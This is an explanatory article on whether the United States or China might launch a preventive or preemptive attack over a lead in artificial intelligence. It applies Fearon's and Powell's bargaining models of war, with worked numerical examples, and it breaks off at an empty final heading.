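# Attacking a Rival Over Its Lead in Artificial Intelligence: Escalation Risks and Mediation

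## What it means to attack over an AI lead

In September 2026 an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, objected to an American think-tank report that listed strikes on Chinese data centres among possible responses to a Chinese breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI). The editorial called the idea a dangerous delusion and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons.

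*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. Stokes examines a choice that governments have long faced over armies, fleets and nuclear programmes. A government that expects a rival to become much stronger can accept the prospect, try to keep up, bargain, or use force while force might still work. Governments now face this choice over AI because some officials and researchers expect it to shift the balance of power unusually fast, and because it depends on data centres, power stations and chip factories, which are large and stay in one place.

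### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack targets a rival that is not about to attack, to stop it from becoming more dangerous later. Israel's air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual example. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and had not yet started the reactor. The Israeli government attacked because of what Iraq might later do with it.

A preemptive attack is one launched in the belief that the other side is about to strike. On 5 June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Defenders of the raid say that Egypt was about to strike. Historians still dispute this, but whether the raid was preemptive depends on what Israel believed.

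People often use "preemptive" and "preventive" interchangeably. Global Times wrote of a "preemptive strike" on data centres, but a strike to keep China from reaching a level of AI it has not yet reached would be preventive. It would be preemptive only if Washington believed that a Chinese attack was imminent. The choice of word matters because "preemptive" suggests self-defence, so a government seeking support for a preventive attack would have a strong reason to call it preemptive.

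AI may also make the line harder to draw in practice. Suppose a government believes that its rival will launch a disabling cyberattack as soon as a new system is ready. The last weeks of work on that system would look from outside much like preparation for an attack, and officials could honestly disagree about which side of the line the case fell on.

### What a lead consists of

An AI lead is the distance, in capability or in months, between one state's most advanced AI systems and another's. People who talk about a lead may mean better models (the trained programs that write, reason or plan), more computing power to train and run them, or armed forces that put AI to use sooner. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, uses a list of five races drawn from earlier writers: to build human-level AI, to spread AI through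 the economy, to dominate the world market for it, to apply it in military and intelligence work, and to avoid a race to the bottom in safety.

A state can be ahead in one of these and behind in another, partly because some advantages are easier to copy than others. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by "distillation", which means training one model on the answers of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and the technique common, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Distillation gives a follower a way to narrow the gap in models without owning more chips. Chips are harder for China to obtain because the United States restricts sales to it of the most advanced ones and of the machines that make them.

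How quickly a military adopts AI depends on whether officers trust a system, whether the data they need reaches it, and whether anyone has worked out how to use the output. A country with the second-best models could therefore, in principle, be the first to field them well. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that China's military already uses AI to boost its combat power, and mentioned targeting in particular.

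Analysts at the bank JPMorganChase think the United States is betting that the most capable models will yield an advantage nobody can challenge, while China is betting that adoption, scale and building AI into physical systems will count for more. Jackson adds that, under either strategy, fast adopters also suffer the harm from accidents and disruption, so a country that reaches advanced AI first could still fall behind one that manages the damage better.

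Whether an attack would help a government that feels threatened depends a good deal on which kind of lead it fears. Destroying data centres reduces a rival's computing power, but it has little effect on methods the rival's engineers already know and none on weapons its army already has.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Most of the fear is about systems that do not yet exist, or whose existence is disputed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper on whether AGI could make war more likely, uses nearly the same definition, as does Stokes. Neither definition specifies how broad the range must be, and Jackson notes growing doubt among specialists that there will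 be a recognisable moment when someone achieves AGI.

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, sets the bar a little higher, at AI that surpasses human intelligence in all fields. Many heads of leading AI companies, he writes, expect "scaling laws" to go on holding: performance improves at a predictable rate as developers add data, computing power and model size. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the phrase in an American official statement need not refer to anything beyond today's systems.)

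A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority so large that rivals could no longer resist the state that holds it. AGI and superintelligence do not by definition confer this advantage. The usual argument that they could is that if AI systems can do the work of improving AI, a small lead may widen by itself, and the leader may then use the same capacity to develop weapons. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, write of a century of military science taking place every decade, and say that no existing institution has prepared for such a pace.

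According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American officials who grew worried after the release of ChatGPT came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. These beliefs support one another. If AGI arrived gradually, a rival a few months behind would have time to respond, and the case for desperate measures would be much weaker even if the technology proved as powerful as its builders hope.

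In a CNAS report, Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by using it for specific tasks that it does more cheaply than the alternatives, and this could sometimes fail. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, puts more weight on armed forces. It argues that AGI would bring strategic surprise only if its applications were transparent and part of actual military capabilities. Given this uncertainty, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race to it, whatever course the technology takes.

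None of this is evidence in the ordinary sense, because nobody has watched a state acquire AGI and then try to use it against another. Stokes describes his method as informed speculation. The researchers at OpenAI call expert disagreement on the subject reasonable, which seems right. That is not very reassuring, though, because a government that fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage can act without proof.

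### What counts as military action

An attack over an AI lead can range from covert sabotage to open military strikes. In covert cyber sabotage, an attacker breaks into a rival's networks to corrupt a model during training, for example, or to damage a data centre's cooling and power supply. The victim may take a while to learn that the fault was deliberate, and longer to learn who caused it. Agents on site can do similar damage by hand. A blockade is open and slower. Warships and aircraft keep chips, machinery or fuel from reaching the rival, which harms its whole economy as well as its AI programme. The most extreme attacks are air and missile strikes on data centres, power plants or chip factories.

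In TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes judges that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation and that strikes would be the most dangerous option. Iran had already hit Amazon cloud data centres with missiles, according to the same article. A strike on commercial computing is therefore no longer hypothetical, though Iran attacked during an existing war rather than starting one.

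Much hostile conduct falls short of military action. Export controls and the theft of technology can do a rival serious harm, and Beijing describes the American chip restrictions as containment, but they involve no force. Reconnaissance is harder to classify, because an intruder who maps a network has done no damage yet, but a defender who finds him cannot easily tell whether he came to look or to prepare an attack. In March 2026 a Chinese reporter asked about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated probing of China's power grids and utilities, to find flaws it could exploit in a conflict. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the spokeswoman replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace.

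### The state behind and the leader

Preventive attacks over AI could come from either direction, and arguments that hold for one often fail for the other.

The state that is behind may attack to stop the leader because it fears what the leader will be able to do once its AI systems mature. It must act before they do. In Stokes's scenario, China makes a surprise breakthrough and the United States, suddenly behind, tries to undo it. The same logic applies with the countries reversed. If American companies came close to AGI, Chinese leaders could consider sabotaging the project while they still could. The writer at TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres.

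The leader may instead attack to keep others from catching up, so that it remains the only country with the superior system. It worries less about soon being at another country's mercy than about keeping a lead it expects to lose. It may also believe that its new capabilities make an attack easier or safer than it would have been a year earlier. Again, either country could be the leader.

Burdette and Demelash compared such cases using three scenarios. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The September dispute, by contrast, was about an attack to deny a rival its breakthrough. Because there have been no wars over AGI to study, their ranking rests only on careful reasoning about incentives.

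It also matters which lead is meant, because a country that is ahead in AI models but behind in military adoption could see itself as both the leader and the threatened party.

### Two governments and a handful of companies

The United States and China are the main case because nobody else is close to either of them in AI. Segal credits the United States with forty notable AI models in 2024, China with fifteen and Europe with three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI chip cluster capacity and China had about 15 per cent. These figures have aged, but they show how far ahead of the rest of the world both countries were.

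Each of the two also says publicly that it fears the other's lead. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. A day later, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back other countries, WYSO reported. China's Defence Ministry had gone further in March, when its spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that Beijing opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Such statements serve a purpose at home and abroad. They show that either government could invoke this fear, but not that either is weighing an attack.

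Unlike in the nuclear rivalry, private companies build the technology. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous and barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. In the United States, the companies supply most of the money. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. The companies also understand their systems better than the officials meant to oversee them, so a breakthrough could surprise Washington almost as much as Beijing.

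American AI companies also do not always do what their government wants. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran. According to Segal, the interests of Chinese firms and the state sometimes differ too, but the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it.

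The role of private companies in AI development makes it harder for a rival to judge a government's intentions. A company may push ahead for commercial reasons but appear from abroad to be leading a national bid for dominance. Its data centres may serve hospitals and banks as well as the armed forces, possibly in several countries, so an attack on an AI programme would also harm many people who have no part in it. If Washington promised Beijing that it would not exploit an AI lead, it would be promising partly on behalf of firms it does not fully control.

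## Why an expected shift in power can make war look rational

Political scientists studied promises of this kind long before AI, because they bear on an old puzzle about war. Fighting destroys lives, money and property, so two governments that expect much the same result from a war should both prefer to settle on something close to that result. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why governments that weigh the costs carefully sometimes fight anyway.

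### The bargain that should exist

In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. But any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

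Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. If the stake is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would have costs of a for state A and b for state B, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement, even when one side is very likely to win.

Some things are hard to divide, and sole possession of a technology may be one of them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the two states could still draw lots, each with the same chance of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

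So a government's expectation of gain does little to explain why it attacked, and neither does the absence of a world government to stop it. Both can be present even when a bargain better than war is available. Fearon thinks two other explanations hold up.

One reason rivals may fail to reach a deal is that governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, which they have reasons to hide or exaggerate. If each player in the $100 game felt sure of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no split would satisfy both. Telling each other how strong they are would not solve the problem, because a player who wants a better deal will overstate his strength. Fearon gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Japan's military chief gave his country an even chance of winning, while the Russians expected to win easily. The Japanese could not correct them without revealing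 how they planned to fight.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. This problem matters more for an attack over an AI lead because it can cause war even between governments that agree on all the facts.

### Fear of the peace to come

Suppose one state is rising and the other is declining, meaning that the declining state's chance of winning a war between them is about to fall. A state can be declining in this sense even if it grows richer and builds better AI every month, whether it is ahead of its rival or behind.

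The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has a strong reason to offer a generous deal. But once it is stronger, it can reopen the deal, and its rival will have to give way. Because both governments know this in advance, the declining state may prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

An expected shift in power can lead to war even if neither government is aggressive or misreads the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect a later attack. It fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker, so a sincere promise never to attack would not remove its reason for war.

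The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its rival would gain no leverage from growing stronger, and the declining state would lose its reason to fight this year. But the rival knows that next year the declining state would rather accept worse terms than fight.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, add to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The logic can be made exact without settling whether AI would shift power that far.

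### The condition for an attack

This derivation simplifies Fearon's model. Two states dispute something, such as territory or control over the terms of trade, that is worth 1 a year for ever to whoever holds it. The discount factor δ measures how much they care about the future. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now. Holding the whole stake for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−δ).

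If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability p. The winner takes the whole stake and the loser gets nothing. The attacker also pays a one-off cost c, which covers everything it loses in the war, including damage from retaliation. Attacking is worth

p/(1−δ) − c

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1, because the rising state has nothing more to concede. Next year its chance of winning drops to p−Δ. A war at that point would be worth (p−Δ)/(1−δ) − c, and the rising state needs to offer only just enough to match it. If the figure is negative, the rising state can offer nothing at all, since its rival would rather go without than fight. Waiting is therefore worth at most

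1 + δ·max(0, (p−Δ)/(1−δ) − c)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. The declining state attacks when

p/(1−δ) − c > 1 + δ·max(0, (p−Δ)/(1−δ) − c)

Some numbers help, though they are illustrations and not estimates for any country. Let δ be 0.9, so that the whole stake is worth 10. Let the declining state's chance of winning be 0.6 now and 0.3 after the shift. Attacking is worth 6 − c. Waiting is worth 1 plus 0.9 times whatever remains of 3 − c. If the war costs 3 or more, nothing remains, and the comparison is between 6 − c and 1. Attack pays if c is below 5, or half the value of everything in dispute. (If the war costs less than 3, attack pays by a wider margin.)

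Fearon's published inequality allows the declining state's expected payoff next year to fall below zero. With the same numbers, the limit would therefore be 23, more than twice the value of the whole stake.

Any fall of 0.1 or more in the chance of winning gives the same limit of 5, so beyond that point the limit depends on how likely the state is to win today, not on the size of the fall. A state with a 0.9 chance of winning now, and facing a similar fall, would attack at any cost below 8. This may be one reason Burdette and Demelash thought a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than a war to prevent one, since a state that already has AGI would probably rate its chances higher.

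Whether attacking is rational depends heavily on how fast power shifts. Suppose the war costs 4. If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.3 in one year, it does better by attacking than by waiting. If the same drop happens in four equal yearly steps, it never does better by attacking, because each year the rising state can compensate it for that year's loss.

Patience makes war more likely in this model, because leaders who give more weight to the future are more open to the argument for a preventive attack. In the example, a government that valued next year's benefits at only half of this year's would not attack even if war cost it nothing.

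### Powell's wider version

Powell showed that the same logic covers more than preventive war. In his model, each side could secure a certain amount by force. Because war is wasteful, peace leaves a surplus beyond those two amounts combined. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could secure by force is about to grow by more than that surplus.

This test is stricter than the one above, because meeting it guarantees war whichever side makes the offers. The worked example assumed that the rising state, once strong, would keep everything saved by avoiding war. Suppose instead that it left all the savings to its rival. It could secure 7 by force next year, less its own war cost k, so it could credibly leave the declining state 3 + k. The declining state would then gain by attacking only if c + 0.9k were less than 2.3. If c and k were equal, each would have to be less than about 1.2.

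The large gap between 1.2 and 5 depends on how the stronger state would later share the benefits of peace. Anything that could make it share them fairly would remove many of the cases in which attack looks rational. The result also depends on how destructive war is. In one variant, fighting destroys part of the stake, states are patient, and the savings again go to the declining side. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, attack looks rational only when the expected shift in power is more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough.

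Powell's condition also covers preemptive attack. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates instead gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range, making other disagreements harder to settle.

States may also bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Powell gives the Golan Heights as an example, and advanced chips seem to be another. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker side concedes a little at a time and no war follows. If a single concession would shift power sharply, the weaker side may fight rather than make it. The risk of war therefore depends largely on whether an extra shipment of chips adds a little to a country's power or takes it past a threshold where its power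 jumps.

Powell describes one route to war that does not require a shift in power. A state that must keep paying indefinitely to deter its rival may come to prefer fighting one war to try to remove the threat. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter about the Soviet Union.

### Doubt and delay

So far the declining state has known that the shift was coming. Suppose instead that it gives the shift a probability of q, and that the war would cost 4. Attacking is worth 6 − 4, or 2. If the state waits, it gets 1 this year. If the shift then comes, it gets nothing afterwards. If the shift does not come, it has a position worth 2 next year, which counts as 1.8 today, for a total of 2.8. Attacking is better than waiting when 2 is greater than q + 2.8(1−q), so q must exceed about 0.44.

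A government that gave the shift one chance in three would wait. If the cost were 2, the threshold would fall to about 0.22. Governments may therefore need less evidence to persuade themselves to try covert sabotage than to launch missile strikes. This assumes they think sabotage would work as well, which is doubtful.

The condition also assumes that victory would prevent the shift permanently. An attack on data centres would probably only delay it, since the engineers' knowledge would survive. Suppose preventing the shift is worth the same amount every year. With δ at 0.9, permanent prevention is worth ten times that amount, while a two-year delay is worth 1.9 times, or 19 per cent as much. A five-year delay would be worth about 41 per cent as much. A government willing to accept losses of up to 5 for permanent prevention should accept no more than 0.95 for a two-year delay.

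This is a serious objection to attacking an AI programme, but it depends on the gains being equal from year to year. If the attacker expected to reach AGI itself within those two years and keep the advantage, the delay could be worth nearly as much as permanent prevention. A state that fears a rival's lead because it believes AGI would bring sudden and lasting dominance has the same reason to value a short delay.

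### When the rival can hide its progress

In the derivation, power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come instead from military investments that governments choose to make. In their model, peace holds if the rival can see the investment perfectly, because the rising state knows that a decisive programme would provoke an attack and so does not start the programme.

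A state that expects to escape detection may try to build up its strength in secret and reveal it only when its rival can no longer prevent it. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that any programme exists. A state with no programme can therefore be attacked because it cannot prove that it has none.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) added time to the problem. In their model, one state may work on a nuclear weapon while another monitors it imperfectly. Both the programme's progress and the observer's discovery of that progress depend partly on chance. If the two states reach no deal, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. It sometimes waits too long, and the other state unexpectedly acquires the weapon. It can also attack a programme that was further from success than it believed.

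Waiting makes sense because an early attack would bring all the harm of a war to stop a weapon that may never be built. Once the weapon exists, Bas and Coe find no further reason for war in their model, because the two states bargain on the basis of the new balance of power. The danger is therefore concentrated in the period just before the weapon is completed. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence on nuclear programmes fits this pattern, and that progress and intelligence estimates explain how most of these confrontations went.

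It is less clear how far this applies to AI. AGI development may lack the recognisable end point that a nuclear programme has. A state that cannot tell when its rival is close cannot safely wait until the last moment to attack, so it might attack earlier or never settle on a time.

Perfect monitoring is a remedy in Debs and Monteiro's model, but Bas and Coe found that smaller improvements in monitoring can encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons, as can measures that slow its programme. One plausible reason is that an observer confident of seeing the final steps will tolerate the early ones. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, which summarises the study, also lists sabotage, missile defence and the ability to attack as measures that may backfire, because what discourages one state may encourage another.

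Clearer knowledge of a rival's aims can also make war more likely. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

In separate work on nonproliferation agreements, Bas and Coe found that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. The late deal has to be more generous, even though it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, not just sanctions. A state that expects the more generous offer will turn down the early one and continue its programme. If AI followed the same pattern, governments might refuse to bargain seriously until the most dangerous moment.

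### Trade barriers and chip controls

In some models, states can avoid war by accepting a smaller loss. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, ask why countries keep trade barriers that make both sides poorer. In their model, a rising state can open its market fully or leave a barrier in place. The barrier shrinks the prize, including what the winner of a war would get, but does not slow the shift in power.

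In the worked example, suppose that the barrier reduces the stake from 1 a year to 0.6, and that the rising state keeps the barrier in place until the dangerous year has passed. The declining state now attacks only if war costs less than 3, down from 5. Both sides lose some trade, but they avoid a war when its cost would be between 3 and 5.

Liu and Wen apply this to relations between the United States and China. They argue that Chinese trade barriers helped keep relations calm before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that removing the barriers enlarged the market and sped up the shift in power, which made the trade war of 2018 more likely. This explanation fits the case, but many others could too, and the trade war consists mostly of tariffs rather than armed conflict.

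American controls on chip exports are a different kind of barrier, because the state that fears losing ground imposes them to slow its rival down. Liu and Wen contrast their model with a 2021 model by Schram that is closer to this case. In Schram's model, a declining state uses low-level conflict to slow the shift. The arithmetic above gives some support to this idea, because a shift that makes war worthwhile if it happens in one year may not do so if it is spread over four.

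The controls could reduce Washington's incentive to attack but increase Beijing's. If Beijing believes the controls will leave it permanently behind, it will see the United States as the rising state and have a stronger reason to act early.

*Hedging for Better Bets* argues, more hopefully, that limited containment can make preventive war unnecessary even when the shift in power is large. In its model, the declining state does not know whether its rival is hostile. Containment makes it less rewarding for a hostile rival to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. For this to apply to chips, China would need some way of cooperating that Washington noticed and rewarded.

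The rising state can also slow its own rise. Fearon notes that it may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength if doing so prevents an attack. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021), a three-player model of how alliances form, similarly finds that allies limit how strong their alliance becomes, or how fast it grows, to avoid provoking a common enemy. It also finds that preventive wars should be rare because the conditions that make them most attractive also make them unlikely.

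### Leaders, factions and misjudgement

All these models treat a state as a single person who weighs gains and losses correctly. Even Fearon does not claim that preventive motives often cause war by themselves, and he cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued in 1987 that they rarely do. Fearon thinks that in 1914 these motives made Berlin more willing to take risks that had other causes.

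One rival explanation is psychological. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that leaders often treat their information about an opponent as more precise than it is. He argues that this happens most when the officials who run diplomacy have no part in making the estimates and when leaders have no combat experience. In the example above, where attacking is the better choice if the shift is more than 44 per cent likely, a leader who reads weak evidence as near certainty would start a war that a more careful leader, facing the same facts and costs, would avoid.

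Diplomatic records give this some support. A rational leader who meets unexpected firmness should wonder whether the other side is stronger than he thought, but Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case of a government lowering its estimate of its own chances for this reason.

Domestic politics is another possible reason for war. Leaders may benefit from a war that soldiers fight and taxpayers fund. In Powell's version, the ruling faction fights because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the stake and that the state would win with probability 0.6. A unified state would accept any settlement worth more than 48 per cent of the stake, and its rival would concede up to 68 per cent, which leaves a wide range of possible deals.

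Suppose that the ruling faction has an even chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90 per cent chance after a victory, and that the faction out of power receives a fifth of what the state has. By Powell's formula, the ruling faction would prefer peace only if it were offered about 71 per cent. The rival country will not concede that much, so the two countries fight, although both would be better off with a settlement.

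The right remedy depends on which explanation applies. Slowing the shift or sharing its benefits would help with a commitment problem. It would help less if a leader has misjudged the evidence, and it might not help at all if a leader needs a victory to stay in office.

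## What leaders would have to believe about AI

The models of preventive war take the coming shift in power as given, or attach a single probability to it. A government thinking of attacking over AI would have to arrive at that probability through several beliefs about a technology that nobody has yet seen at full strength:

1. AI will transform military power.
2. The change will come fast.
3. The first state to get there will keep its advantage.
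4. That state will use the advantage against its rival.
5. An attack would stop or seriously delay it.
6. The attacker could bear the costs, including retaliation.

The shift in power happens only if the first four beliefs are all true. In the earlier worked example, with a war that cost 4, attacking was the better choice only if the shift was more than about 44 per cent likely. A leader who gave each of the four beliefs an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it held, would put the shift at 41 per cent and wait. At 85 per cent each, the leader would put it at 52 per cent and attack. Someone who hears all four as a single story may not realise that their probabilities have to be multiplied.

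Burdette and Demelash group much the same considerations into four variables: the character of the expected shift, how well different preventive strategies would work, what their downsides would be, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. "Conflict" here includes excessive demands that a stronger rival might make without fighting. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables from the later RAND version of their paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first.

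### Military power and the nuclear deterrent

Many people in government already hold some form of the first belief. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), which draws partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, states flatly that AI will reshape the balance of power. Pruet, Makanju and their colleagues work for OpenAI, which has an interest in the claim. The interviews are better evidence of what officials think than of what AI will do, but a decision to attack would depend on what officials think.

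James Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied much of the theory of preventive war, argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that each side can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. His essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and Perry World House. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Even an enormous boom driven by AGI would not let a country safely conquer a nuclear rival.

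To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that nobody can test in real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. A cyberattack on the weapons' control systems would probably disable them only temporarily, and the defender can cut those systems off from outside networks. The rival could respond to a missile shield with decoys, bombs smuggled into the country or underwater drones released near its ports.

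Fearon allows for exceptions. He has no answer to an AGI that could control people's minds. He also accepts that better targeting could help a state seize less vital territory, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. This second exception matters because China and the United States seem more likely to fight over Taiwan than over any other dispute.

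If he is right, the case for attack is weaker, because the leader could extract less from its rival later and a rival that attacked now would risk nuclear retaliation. A government that rejected his view of the future would still face that risk, since the leader's missiles would work on the day of the attack, whatever AGI might do to them later.

Fearon also objects to the habit of assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, he writes, the only rational policy would be to immediately destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Even racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers.

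People who have thought hard about whether superintelligence would be decisive give very different estimates. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who wrote *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that alone developed it would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had also looked into the question replied that he put the likelihood below 10 per cent, for reasons similar to Fearon's.

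### How fast, and for how long

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if it undermined the rival's nuclear deterrent and brought a very rapid leap in military capability. Rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it.

People who expect such a leap usually assume that AI will improve AI. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Fearon, forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that it would then take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. Fearon explains this kind of delay by noting that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions by people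 who want different things, and whose disagreements can't be settled by intelligence alone.

Fear of a rival's sudden leap in AI justifies an attack only if the leap is slow enough for the state behind to respond. If the leap is too slow, however, the leader might never get far enough ahead to be dangerous. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that growth over months to years would leave time to notice and act. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

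Whether a lead would last depends partly on theft. If a follower could keep stealing the leader's models even as they improved rapidly, it might never have a large gap in capability to fear. Delaney notes, however, that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had identical models.

Leaders would have to judge all this with poor information. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the summary of a paper on possible responses to losing the race, suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong. But leaders who cannot tell how large or near the danger is could also be less willing to take great risks.

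### What the leader would do with its advantage

Even an overwhelming advantage gives other states a reason for war only if they expect to suffer from it. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney uses Fearon's commitment problem to explain why they might. Treaties hold partly because other countries can punish a government that breaks them, for instance by withdrawing trade or military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have to fear this punishment, so its earlier promises would be worth little.

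On this account, China would not need to object to American superintelligence itself. If Washington could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth and leave other countries alone, China would be far better off accepting than risking nuclear war. Delaney thinks a credible guarantee of this kind would reduce the danger more than anything else, but that it would be very hard to give.

Beijing would have some reason for fear. The United States has overthrown or tried to overthrow governments it saw as a threat to its interests. American advocates of an AI lead have also stated their aims openly. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and so bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

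Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while losing almost nothing. If Washington had only a decisive advantage, it might leave China alone because a confrontation would divert resources from rapid growth at home, sacrifice trade, and put American cities at risk if some Chinese warheads survived. A country can hold a great deal of power over another for a long time without using it, but Beijing would have to rely on that restraint continuing.

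### Whether an attack would work at a bearable cost

The leader could make its computing equipment harder to destroy by moving data centres underground or training models across many locations. In the passages that Clark quotes, the RAND researchers recommend investing in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI turns out to require very large computing facilities, so that its development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

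The third and fifth beliefs are also linked, because both depend on whether the lead is in computing power or in methods. A lead in computing power may last because it is hard to copy, but an attack on buildings can reduce it. A lead in methods would survive such an attack, but spies and departing employees can carry the methods abroad, so the follower has less need to attack.

An attacker stands to lose far more from some kinds of attack than from others. Mueller notes that making an attack less likely to succeed deters only when the attacker has a lot to lose by trying. A government that launched missiles at a nuclear-armed country could lose its own cities. A cyber operation against a training run might take a little money and cause some diplomatic trouble, so a government could try it even with a poor chance of success.

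Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might expect conventional strikes to lead only to a limited war, because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear one. They add that having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, since a non-nuclear attack might seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. The RAND researchers similarly say that leaders might risk using force if they thought it could save them from being at a hostile rival's mercy without starting a general war that could leave them just as badly off.

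### Delaney's estimate

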